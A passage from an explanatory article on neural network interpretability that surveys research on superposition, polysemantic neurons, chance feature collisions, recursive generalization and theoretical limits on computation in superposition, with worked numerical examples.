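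The number of features a layer can use depends on how often they are active as well as on how many directions are available. A space with m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with m. If a million features were each active 1% of the time, however, about 10,000 would be active at once, which is far above either figure in the previous paragraph. A layer could use that many features only if they were active much less often. For a fixed activity rate, Elhage and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of recoverable features that grows only in proportion to m.

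### Sharing out the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where ‖w_i‖ is the length of the feature's direction vector and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Overlap increases the denominator and lowers the capacity, and an ignored feature counts as 0. In the three-feature code, each feature has

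C = 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3

and the total is 2. Giving A and B their own dimensions and ignoring C also makes a total of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed the number of dimensions, so superposition only divides a fixed budget into smaller parts.

Capacity does not measure how accurately a network can recover a feature. In the three-feature code, removing the ReLU from the readout leaves each feature's capacity at 2/3 but multiplies the expected error by 100.

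Treating capacity as a limited quantity divided among features helps explain when a network should share dimensions. At the lowest loss, a little more capacity should reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would reduce it further. A feature gets a full dimension if the last bit of that capacity still reduces the loss by more than this amount, and no capacity if even the first bit would reduce it by less. Sharing therefore requires diminishing returns, meaning that the first half of a dimension reduces the loss more than the second half. With increasing returns, the best allocation gives each feature either a full dimension or nothing.

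Scherlis and colleagues analyze when features should share neurons in a small network whose neurons square their inputs. The network has to approximate a weighted sum of squared features with fewer neurons than features. In this model, sharing can lower the loss only if the features' kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is high when most of the variation comes from rare large values. At or below 3, the network either represents a feature without sharing or leaves it out.

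For a feature that is active with probability p, and uniformly distributed around zero when it is active, the kurtosis is 1.8/p. The kurtosis threshold of 3 corresponds to a feature that is active 60% of the time, which is not very sparse. If a feature is active 1% of the time, its kurtosis is 180, and it gets a fraction of a dimension when its importance is between about 1/90 of the cutoff for a full dimension and the cutoff itself. These numbers apply to one unusual network and are not estimates for language models.

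### The toy model and its phases

All of this shows that overlapping codes can have a lower loss, but not that training finds them. Elhage and colleagues tested that with a very small network. They imagined a larger network with one neuron for each of n features, and trained a toy model to squeeze those n numbers into m dimensions and recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each input feature x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is

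L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The importance weight I_i stands for how useful feature i would be to a real network. Training sets W and b. Because the researchers made up the features, they could look at W to see how the model had stored each one.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the model stored depended on sparsity. When all the features were always active, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it stored the top four as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, at any sparsity.

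The loss formula explains the preference for opposite directions. When only feature i is active, at strength 1, the error it causes on another feature j is

I_j · ReLU(w_j · w_i + b_j)²

If the two directions point away from each other, their dot product is negative and, with no bias, the ReLU sets it to zero, so there is no error. Without the ReLU, a negative overlap would add as much squared error as a positive one of the same size.

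Elhage and colleagues studied the transitions in a model with two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's importance from 0.1 to 10, along with the sparsity. The model could store only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. A simplified version with on/off features shows what determines the boundaries between these outcomes. Let I be the second feature's importance and p the probability that each feature is active, and assume the model outputs zero for a feature it doesn't store.

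| What the model does | Expected loss | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the second feature | Ip | I < p / (1 − p) |
| Stores both in opposite directions | (1 + I)p² | I is between the two limits |
| Gives the second feature the only dimension | p | I > (1 − p) / p |

At p = 1%, the two limits are 1/99 and 99, so superposition is the better strategy unless one feature is about a hundred times as important as the other. At p = 50%, both limits equal 1, so superposition is never better. The trained models also switched abruptly between storage strategies, which Elhage and colleagues compare to the phase changes of water.

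In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the loss exactly for a version of the model without biases and found another solution. When both features are important and often active, the model can store them in nearly the same direction, so the readout can't separate them. He also found that one of the apparent boundaries was gradual. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research replicated the main results but reported that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other nonlinearities. The pentagons and other regular shapes may be even less general, and Elhage and colleagues thought they were probably at least partly a quirk of the model.

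Strictly speaking, this toy model has no neurons that could be polysemantic, because its hidden layer has no nonlinearity and so no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another version with ten features, five neurons and a ReLU in the hidden layer. When each feature was active at least half the time, every neuron carried one feature. As the features became rarer, some neurons began to carry several features while others still carried one. When each feature was active about 8% of the time or less, all five neurons were polysemantic. This directly demonstrates that a shortage of neurons can produce polysemanticity, although the researchers showed the best of 1,000 training runs at each level of sparsity, and a typical run may do worse.

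How features shared space in these experiments depended on how often they occurred together. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions, so each could interfere with the other only when the other was absent. Features that always occurred together took directions at right angles if there was room, and otherwise ended up side by side or merged into one. Superposition should therefore often combine largely unrelated features, as in the original reading of the cat-and-car neuron. But it can also combine related ones, so a neuron with several related meanings is not strong evidence against superposition.

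### Evidence from trained networks

Superposition is hard to test for in a trained language model because the features are unknown. Shi and colleagues count features as in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single readout can recover each of them to a stated accuracy. Showing that a layer stores more features than it has neurons would require a list of more features than neurons, and evidence that all of them can be recovered. Researchers can train sparse dictionaries with millions of entries, but they choose the number of entries themselves, so that number is not a count of the model's features.

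The 2026 papers differ in how they describe the evidence for superposition. Ivanitskiy and colleagues write that there is "ample evidence" of it outside toy models. One of their examples is the word vector for "tie", which is roughly a sum of directions related to clothing and to competition results. This supports the idea that features add up as directions, but features can do that without outnumbering the dimensions. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, which seems justified.

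Perhaps the most direct evidence that Shi and colleagues review comes from experiments by Wes Gurnee and colleagues on the Pythia language models in 2023. In the early layers, individual neurons responded both to a particular compound word and to unrelated word combinations. For one compound, adding up the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other combinations. This is the expected result if the network stored the compound across several shared neurons and relied on their other meanings not occurring together. Gurnee and colleagues interpreted it as superposition but did not try to show that there were more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues add that each neuron might instead detect some finer property that the compound shares with the other combinations.

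A second line of evidence is the relationship between a model's width and its loss. Using a toy model with strong superposition, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted that loss would fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width. In open-weight language models, they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted 1. For this comparison, they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the vectors the model uses to score the next token, so the number of features was known and exceeded the number of dimensions. But the result covers only the final step of the network, and other mechanisms might produce a similar exponent.

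Superposition could also explain some adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that cause large errors. An attacker could slightly activate many overlapping features so that their interference adds up on one target. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Tests in larger networks have given conflicting results. When researchers trained networks to resist such attacks, one indirect measure suggested that superposition decreased, while another suggested that the number of features could increase.

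Elhage and colleagues relied mainly on a match between the toy model and what researchers had seen in real neurons. In InceptionV1, for example, later layers seemed to have more polysemantic neurons, and the more specific features of those layers are presumably also rarer. But this evidence depends on the judgement that those neurons are polysemantic, which Cammarata now disputes.

If Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. A language model has many times more MLP neurons than its residual stream has coordinates. Even if each neuron stood for a single distinct feature, the neurons' output directions could not all be at right angles. Some features must therefore overlap in the residual stream, whereas overlap inside an MLP layer depends on how many features the layer has to hold.

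Toy models show that a shortage of dimensions is enough to produce polysemantic neurons, but not that it is the usual cause. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from other causes, such as features being rotated away from the neuron axes.

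## Causes that need no shortage of neurons

A neuron can respond to several features even in a layer with more neurons than features. The features may not align with individual neurons, random starting weights may put two features on the same neuron, or a neuron with one meaning may gain related meanings during training. These causes differ in which features they would combine and in what would happen if the layer were wider, so we should be able to distinguish them by experiment.

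### Features that do not line up with the neurons

Suppose feature A has neuron 1 to itself and feature B has neuron 2. If we rotate both directions by an angle θ, A's becomes (cos θ, sin θ) and B's becomes (−sin θ, cos θ). At 45° the activations are:

| A | B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout of A | Readout of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
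| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere. Their directions have a dot product of zero at every angle, so taking the dot product of the activations with each direction recovers A and B exactly. This works even if A and B are always active, whereas superposition needs features that are rarely active together.

A small rotation mixes the neurons only slightly. At 10°, neuron 1 responds to A with 0.98 and to B with −0.17, so a researcher who looked only at strong activations would probably call it monosemantic.

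The nonlinearity limits where this kind of mixing can occur. If ReLU acts on the two neurons in the table, B alone produces (0, 0.71) instead of (−0.71, 0.71), and the readout gives 1/2 for both features. More generally, if activations are never negative and each feature's direction is the pattern it produces on its own, two features can be at right angles only if no neuron responds to both. Any shared neuron would add a positive term to their dot product, and no negative term could cancel it. A ReLU layer could avoid this restriction if its neurons had a positive resting level that features could raise or lower. Gated neurons can have negative activations, so rotation remains possible in the MLPs of current language models.

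Training might even favour a rotation because the network needs it for a calculation. Suppose a network has to multiply x by y using neurons that square their inputs. It can use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

with one neuron for x + y and another for x − y. For x = 3 and y = 1, this gives (16 − 4)/4 = 3. The two neurons read directions at right angles, and there are only two inputs to represent, but a researcher who varied x and y separately would find that both neurons respond to both. One could also say that x + y and x − y are the real features, in which case neither neuron is mixed.

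If rotation were the only cause of mixing, rotating the activations back would give every feature its own axis. Shi and colleagues note that conventional methods such as independent component analysis find at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. That would be enough to undo a rotation, but not to separate features that outnumber the neurons.

Arora and colleagues found that neuron activations had a hundredfold advantage over MLP output coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B. This is some evidence against an arbitrary rotation inside MLPs, because we wouldn't expect the neuron axes to have such an advantage if the features pointed in random directions relative to the neurons.

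### Collisions from the random start

A network's weights are random before training, so by chance each feature matches one neuron slightly better than it matches the other neurons. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Victor Lecomte and colleagues show that two features can start out matching the same neuron best and stay there, even when other neurons are free. They call this incidental polysemanticity, because the network did not need it to reach a low loss.

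A preliminary report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, sets out the mechanism in a toy model close to that of Elhage and colleagues. The model has n features and at least as many neurons, m. It computes h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh), with no biases, and each training input contains exactly one feature at strength 1. The main addition is a penalty on the absolute size of the activations, known as L1 regularization. The loss is

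L = Σ_i [(1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_i · w_j)² + λ‖w_i‖₁]

where w_i is feature i's direction and ‖w_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The first term rewards reading feature i back at full strength, the second penalizes interference with other features, and the third, with strength λ, favours using few neurons.

Giving each feature its own neuron minimizes this loss, but so does letting two features share a neuron with opposite signs. If w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (−1, 0), their dot product is −1, and ReLU sets it to zero. The second neuron is unused, but using it would not lower the loss.

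At the start of training, each feature has small random weights to all the neurons. Interference is weak as long as there are plenty of neurons, so the other two terms determine what happens to a weight. Leaving out a constant factor, the size of feature i's weight to neuron k changes at the rate

(1 − ‖w_i‖²) |W_ik| − λ

where W_ik is the weight. Large weights grow faster than small ones, but the penalty shrinks all of them at the same speed. For example, if λ = 0.01 and 1 − ‖w_i‖² = 0.05, a weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.005 and a weight of 0.1 shrinks at the same rate. The dividing line is λ/(1 − ‖w_i‖²), which is 0.2 here.

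As the small weights disappear, the length of w_i gets closer to 1. This raises the dividing line, and more weights fall below it. Lecomte and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons a feature uses falls in proportion to 1/(λt)², where t is training time, and reaches one after a time of order 1/λ. The neuron that remains is usually the one that started with the largest weight.

Sometimes two features have the same leading neuron. If their weights to it have the same sign, the features interfere, which pushes both weights to shrink, and at least one feature usually loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, ReLU removes the interference, so both features keep the neuron for the rest of training.

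We can estimate how often this happens with the calculation behind the birthday problem. Any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same leading neuron, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, we should expect 4,950/1,000, or about five, colliding pairs. Only the half with opposite signs should produce lasting mixtures, so the estimate for polysemantic neurons is about 2.5. In general it is roughly

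n² / (4m)

Lecomte and colleagues tested this formula with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. It predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the narrowest layer, a quarter of the total, and four in the widest. The measured number fell in inverse proportion to the number of neurons, as predicted, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate.

Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient way to remove these collisions. For n features, a layer needs more than n²/4 neurons before the expected number of mixed neurons falls below one. That threshold is 2,500 neurons for 100 features and 25 million for 10,000.

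Each mixed neuron in this model has one feature on its positive pole and one on its negative pole, so counting poles instead of neurons, as Cammarata does, would make none of them look mixed. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that two features might also share a neuron without harm if they never occur in the same context and the network can use the context to tell them apart. Counting poles would not necessarily hide this kind of mixing.

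It isn't clear how much of this applies to real networks. In a comment on the report, one reader objected that the training inputs never contain two features at once. Features that share a neuron with opposite signs cancel when both are active, so the reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features occurred together often enough. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that varying how often they do would be useful.

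Another limitation is that few networks are trained with an L1 penalty, as Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge. Their later paper finds that noise in the neurons can have the same effect. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, that training with noise implicitly adds terms to the loss that make neurons fire sparsely. An explicit penalty may therefore be unnecessary, but neither result shows how common these collisions are in language models.

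Lecomte and colleagues propose repairing a mixed neuron by duplicating it, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training. They hope each copy will end up with one of the features. Success wouldn't prove that the original mixture was accidental, because the duplicate is an extra neuron and could also help if the cause was a shortage of neurons.

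### Neurons that grow into related meanings

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to recursive generalization, in which a neuron begins by responding to one pattern and adds related ones as training continues. One neuron responded first to "iy", then also to "diy", which is spelled similarly, and then to "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy".

Ordinary training could plausibly cause such growth. When a ReLU neuron's activation is zero on an input, that input doesn't change the neuron's weights. A neuron can therefore learn a new pattern directly only if it already responds slightly to that pattern, which is more likely when the pattern resembles what the neuron already detects. Training will then strengthen the response if the neuron's output is also useful for the new pattern.

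Cammarata traces the idea to a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper he wrote with Gabriel Goh and others. When they wrote it, he had not watched neurons develop during training. He has since done so and reports that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

His strongest evidence comes from the image classifier InceptionV1. He and his colleagues originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in a version with the same size and training data but with architectural changes of the kind researchers have since adopted to help deep layers learn.

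Better tools alone can't explain this result, because Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and its deep layers were still messy. When he followed the least legible neurons he could find there, they seemed to be expanding to respond to sensible, closely related things rather than unrelated ones. He concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

The comparison shows that a network of this size can be much cleaner than the original, but it is weaker evidence that the original had no shortage of neurons. Cammarata says architectural problems made the later layers "overflow", and a layer can run short of neurons either because it is too small or because it has too many features to represent. If the new architecture moved some of the work to earlier layers, the last layer would have had fewer features to represent, which could also have reduced superposition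 there.

His experiments with model size address this more directly. He trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. If superposition were at work, some neurons in the small networks should instead combine unrelated features, provided that those features are rare and useful enough to be worth storing. A small image classifier might ignore such features. A language model has to predict far more varied material, so it may benefit more from packing them together.

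Cammarata also rejects the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce the term superposition. In it, a car feature appeared to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, and he and his co-authors assumed that later neurons would read it out. He now says that nothing reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata adds that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons for poses that cars, dogs and other objects share. A connection from a car detector to such a neuron would be unsurprising, since the neuron would not be specific to dogs.

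The essay calls itself a "working hypothesis", and other researchers have had time to check only some of its claims. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* quotes academics who urge caution because the work has not been peer reviewed. thezvi considers it a solid contribution but distinguishes two conclusions. Most readers seem to accept that more neurons have a central concept than they had thought, while Cammarata makes the stronger claim that networks follow this one learning principle nearly everywhere.

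Nanda objects that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. If the standard is loose enough, researchers could explain almost any mixed neuron as a result of recursive generalization. They could test this by showing judges real and random groupings without telling them which are which. If the judges found a connection as often in the random groupings as in the real ones, their judgements would not be evidence for the theory.

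For a stricter test, researchers could examine a neuron in a copy of the network saved early in training, predict which other patterns it would start responding to, and check later copies. This would be stricter because explaining "do it yourself" after the fact is much easier than predicting it from "iy".

### Tests that could separate the causes

The different causes lead to different expectations about the features that share a neuron:

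| Cause | Are the meanings similar? | Do they occur together? | Same grouping in another training run? | Effect of more neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Not necessarily | Rarely | Sometimes | Less mixing, unless the network adds more features |
| Rotation | Not necessarily | At any frequency | Only if something favours that rotation | No reliable effect |
| Chance collision | Only by accident | Rarely | Almost never | Mixing falls gradually |
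| Recursive generalization | Yes, from step to step | At any frequency | Probably, at least in part | Narrower meanings |

So far, the evidence on similarity comes mostly from Cammarata's examination of individual neurons. It favours recursive generalization, but that reading depends on whether a shared spelling counts as a similarity. Ait Hou and Hwa point out that earlier work on the causes of polysemanticity, including work on chance collisions, did not check whether the inputs shared a word.

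Testing recursive generalization against superposition also requires separating how similar two features are from how often they occur together. Two kinds of car, for example, are similar but rarely appear in the same photograph. Recursive generalization predicts a neuron that responds to both, but superposition could also produce one, because features that rarely occur together cause little interference when they share a neuron. Pairs for which the theories make different predictions would be better evidence. A neuron that combines two similar features that often occur together would support recursive generalization, while one that combines two dissimilar features that almost never occur together would support superposition or a chance collision.

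Explanations of polysemanticity in sparse autoencoders don't automatically apply to neurons. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that an autoencoder's units become polysemantic when features are likely to be active together, which is nearly the opposite of what superposition predicts for neurons. The argument depends on the probability that features are active together, not on their correlation. Two independent features that are each active 90% of the time are active together 81% of the time, although their correlation is zero. Two features that always activate together, but only 0.1% of the time, are perfectly correlated but have a low probability of joint activity. An autoencoder that can use only a few units at once has a reason to merge features that often appear together, but a language model's neurons are not trained under that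 limit.

Retraining a network from new random weights would be a good test for chance collisions. If features shared neurons by chance, two that shared one in a layer of 1,000 neurons would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing so again in another run, so even a few repeated pairs would be hard to explain as accidents. Lecomte and colleagues counted polysemantic neurons, which doesn't show whether the same features share a neuron in each run. Cammarata's smaller networks had coarser versions of the concepts in his larger ones. This is some indirect evidence against chance, since random groupings would not be expected to produce that pattern. But he changed the size of the networks as well as their starting weights, and a direct comparison would keep the size fixed.

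Researchers have tested the effect of width more directly, though mostly in small networks, as in the toy experiments on chance collisions. Shi and colleagues describe another test, a 2026 study in which Kong and colleagues split neurons into sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. On logic tasks, this lowered measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially when each neuron handled many features. Kong and colleagues attribute the gains to fewer collisions between features, but random splits gave nearly the same improvement.

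This result doesn't identify the original cause, because widening the layer should reduce mixing whether it came from a shortage of neurons or from chance collisions. How the mixing declines would be more informative. If the number of features stays fixed, a shortage ends once there are as many neurons as features, while the number of chance collisions only halves each time the width doubles. Measuring this in a language model would be difficult, because a wider model may also represent more features. Lecomte and colleagues leave open whether examining the finished network is enough to distinguish accidental from necessary polysemanticity, or whether one would need a record of its training.

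## How one weight comes to serve several computations

A weight connects one neuron to another. If each neuron carries a single feature, the weight serves a single purpose, such as making a car detector respond to wheels. If each neuron carries several features, whatever the cause, the weight sets the strength of many connections between features at once.

### Connections between features

Suppose a weight matrix M takes the activations of one layer to the next. Let v_i be the direction of feature i in the first layer, and u_j the direction along which the network reads feature j in the second. When feature i is active at strength 1, it adds v_i to the activations, M turns this into M v_i, and the readout for feature j is

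u_jᵀ M v_i = Σ_ab u_j[a] · M_ab · v_i[b]

This is the effective weight from feature i to feature j. Every entry M_ab appears in the sum for every pair of features, multiplied by feature j's share of neuron a and feature i's share of neuron b, so it drops out only if one of those shares is zero. AISafety.info, a site with introductory articles on AI safety, gives the example of two neurons that carry five features each, where the weight between them affects 25 feature-to-feature connections. The network may need only a few of these, and the rest are side effects.

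The earlier code, with three directions 120° apart in two dimensions, shows how the side effects arise. Let both layers use those directions, for features A, B and C in the first and A′, B′ and C′ in the second. Suppose the network needs only a connection from A to A′. The natural choice of M has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, which gives these effective weights:

| | To A′ | To B′ | To C′ |
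|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| From B | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| From C | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A single nonzero weight has produced nine connections, only one of which is necessary. If only one feature is active, a ReLU after the readout removes the negative values. The four entries of 1/4 remain, so B alone slightly activates B′ and C′. A bias of −1/4 would remove those activations too, but it would also lower A′ from 1 to 3/4.

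Suppose the network also needs a connection from B to B′. Adding it changes all four weights. The top left one rises from 1 to 5/4, and the two off-diagonal ones go from 0 to −0.43. If we then connect C to C′ in the same way, the top left weight becomes 3/2 and the off-diagonal ones return to exactly zero, because C's contribution cancels B's. Two of the three connections contributed to each off-diagonal weight, but someone looking at the finished matrix might conclude that nothing uses those weights. The matrix contains only the sums, not which part came from which connection.

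*Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) calls the use of one weight in several computations "weight entanglement". It attributes this to training, which sends the error signals for many different behaviours through the same matrices.

Mixed neurons are enough to make connections share weights, even without superposition. If two features lie along the diagonals of a two-neuron layer, at right angles to each other, a connection from A to A′ alone sets all four weights to 1/2, and any further connection changes the same four weights. Every unwanted effective weight is still exactly zero, because accidental connections like those in the table require overlapping directions.

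### Pairwise AND with shared neurons

A matrix can only pass features along or add them up. Computing a feature that depends jointly on two others takes a nonlinearity. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) work out whether several such computations can share neurons for a simple task. The input consists of m features that are each on or off, with only a few on at once, and the layer has to compute the AND of every pair. The conjunction neuron from earlier, ReLU(A + B − 1), does this for one pair. Giving every pair its own neuron would take m(m − 1)/2 neurons, on the order of m².

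In this construction, each neuron instead receives a random subset of the inputs, each with a weight of 1, and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are on. To read off the AND of two inputs, one averages the activations of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

Here is a version with seven inputs and seven neurons. With so few neurons a random choice could easily be a bad one, so this version uses evenly balanced subsets instead:

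| Neuron | Inputs it reads | Activation when inputs 1 and 2 are on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 1 |

Each pair of inputs appears together in exactly two neurons. When inputs 1 and 2 are on, their AND reads 1 because they share neurons 6 and 7. Inputs 1 and 3 share neurons 4 and 5, so their AND correctly reads 0. Inputs 1 and 4 share neurons 5 and 7, so their AND reads 1/2, although it should be 0. Whichever two inputs are on, their own AND reads 1 and the other 20 read either 0 or 1/2. A threshold at 3/4 therefore gives the right answer every time, so the seven neurons compute all 21 ANDs.

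This works only if the inputs are sparse. With inputs 1, 2 and 3 all on, neurons 2 to 7 have an activation of 1, and the readout is 1 for 15 pairs, 12 of them incorrectly.

The weight from input 1 to neuron 6 helps compute the AND of input 1 with each of inputs 2, 5 and 6. If we delete it, the output for each of these ANDs falls from 1 to 1/2 when the AND should be true, so it no longer passes the threshold. The other 18 ANDs still work. In a network with one neuron per pair of inputs, deleting an input weight would damage only one AND.

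In the random version, each pair of inputs shares many neurons, and averaging over them reduces the errors. In a layer of d neurons, each input connects to each neuron with probability p = log²m / √d, so two inputs share about p²d = log⁴m neurons. A third active input connects to only a fraction p of those neurons, so it adds roughly p to the average, and this error shrinks as the layer gets wider.

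The headline figure of Hänni and colleagues is that the layer needs a number of neurons of order m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For a million features that is 10,000, against about 500 billion with one neuron per pair. Their theorems distinguish several cases, where ε is the largest error allowed in a readout and s is the largest number of features on at once:

| Task | Neurons needed, ignoring logarithms |
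|---|---|
| All pairs, one neuron each | m² |
| All pairs, shared neurons, each input on its own coordinate | 1/ε² |
| All pairs, shared neurons, inputs already in superposition | √m / ε² |
| Deep circuit with m features per layer | m^(2/3) · s² |

The deep circuit needs more neurons than the single layer because small errors from interference would otherwise grow from one layer to the next. Hänni and colleagues add layers that shrink these errors before the next computation.

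As Shi and colleagues point out, the second row of the table omits a factor of log⁸m, which is about 25 billion for a million features. That is only a twentieth of 500 billion, and allowing an error of 1/4 multiplies the factor by 16, which removes most of the saving. These results describe how the number of neurons needed grows in the limit of very many features, so they don't show that a network of practical size would save neurons this way.

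Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already allows a linear readout of every AND. This makes it more plausible that training could find such a solution, because training would not have to build the ANDs from nothing. But it also means a network can contain a readable AND that none of its later weights use.

### How many features a set of weights can compute

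Adler and Shavit (2024) prove a limit to this sharing in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They show that a network computing m′ features needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. Just representing m′ features can take only on the order of log m′ neurons when few features are active at a time.

The lower bound follows from a counting argument. If a network's architecture is fixed, only its weights determine which m′ ANDs it computes and in which order. Any one set of ANDs can be ordered in m′! ways, so the weights need at least log₂(m′!) bits, or roughly m′ log₂ m′, to distinguish between the orders. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits. If each weight holds eight bits, the network needs at least 2.3 million weights, which would fill a square matrix about 1,500 neurons wide. The argument holds for any nonlinearity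 and any arrangement of the neurons, and Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that make mistakes on some inputs.

They also give a construction that comes close to the bound, using about √m′ · log m′ neurons. In its basic form, each AND gets its own random set of neurons, and both of its inputs feed into that set. Hänni and colleagues instead give each *input* a random set of neurons, and compute an AND using the neurons that its two inputs share. The first arrangement is better for inputs that appear in few ANDs, and the second for inputs that appear in many.

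Shi and colleagues explain that the bound is consistent with the table above, where √m neurons were enough for about m²/2 ANDs, because the tasks differ. A network that always computes every pair doesn't need its weights to specify which pairs to compute, so the counting argument doesn't apply to it.

A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features of this kind. For 1,000 neurons, ignoring constants, that is about 100,000 features from a million weights. So features can greatly outnumber neurons, but not weights. Several computations may share a weight, but each also uses several weights.

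Adler and Shavit conclude that the same lower bound applies to three ways of shrinking a network: removing weights (pruning), storing weights at lower precision, and training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. If the network has to compute m′ arbitrary features, no such method can reduce its description below order m′ log m′ bits without losing some of them. The bound holds however the features are packed into neurons.

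The bound doesn't by itself give a safe pruning percentage, because it applies to an architecture that must be able to compute *any* list of features in a large family, given the right weights. A trained network computes only one list, which may have regularities that allow a shorter description. Shi and colleagues therefore caution that anyone applying the bound to pruning would first have to show that the model's task meets the bound's assumptions. That isn't currently possible for a language model, because nobody has a list of the features it computes.

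### Overlapping codes in trained networks

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 on/off inputs and 16 hidden neurons to detect whether at least one of eight ANDs was true. Each input belonged to exactly one AND.

Little structure was visible in the raw weight matrix, but the two columns of weights for each AND's inputs were nearly identical once they were placed side by side and limited to the neurons that raise the final output. The AND of inputs 3 and 11, for instance, had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. This is essentially the arrangement in which each AND has its own set of neurons, though the sets overlapped, and neuron 4 responded to four different ANDs.

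The network also used neurons that lower the output. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different ANDs, so the answer should be "false" if only those two are on. But both feed neurons 0 and 4, which push the output towards "true". Neuron 3 offsets this. Its weights from inputs 3 and 4 are both positive, so it fires and lowers the output. Its weights from inputs 3 and 11, which do form an AND, have opposite signs, so it has much less effect when both are on.

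Eight ANDs would have fitted into 16 neurons without sharing, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the mixing here. Adler and colleagues suggest that many more solutions use overlapping sets of neurons than separate ones, so training is more likely to end up in a solution with overlap. They haven't proved this, but it resembles the chance collisions described earlier.

Their larger tests give less support to the idea that trained networks approach the theoretical limits. In networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, trained to compute ANDs of four inputs each, training errors began to accumulate when the number of ANDs reached the number of hidden neurons.

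Training can also spread a computation across many neurons instead of a small set. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained one-layer ReLU networks on the all-pairs AND task. When given more neurons, the networks spread each computation as widely as possible, which reduced the error. In such a network, a typical weight would take part in a large share of the computations.

### The dispute over compressed computation

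In another test, a network must apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. A network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the other 50 has an average squared error of 0.0833 per active input. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network that had a lower error than this and appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation. Braun's network represented the inputs as random directions that were nearly, but not exactly, at right angles, and it added the neurons' output to a copy of the input. Each input therefore leaked slightly into the outputs for the others. Bhagat and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to training a plain one-layer network on the target

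y = ReLU(x) + Mx

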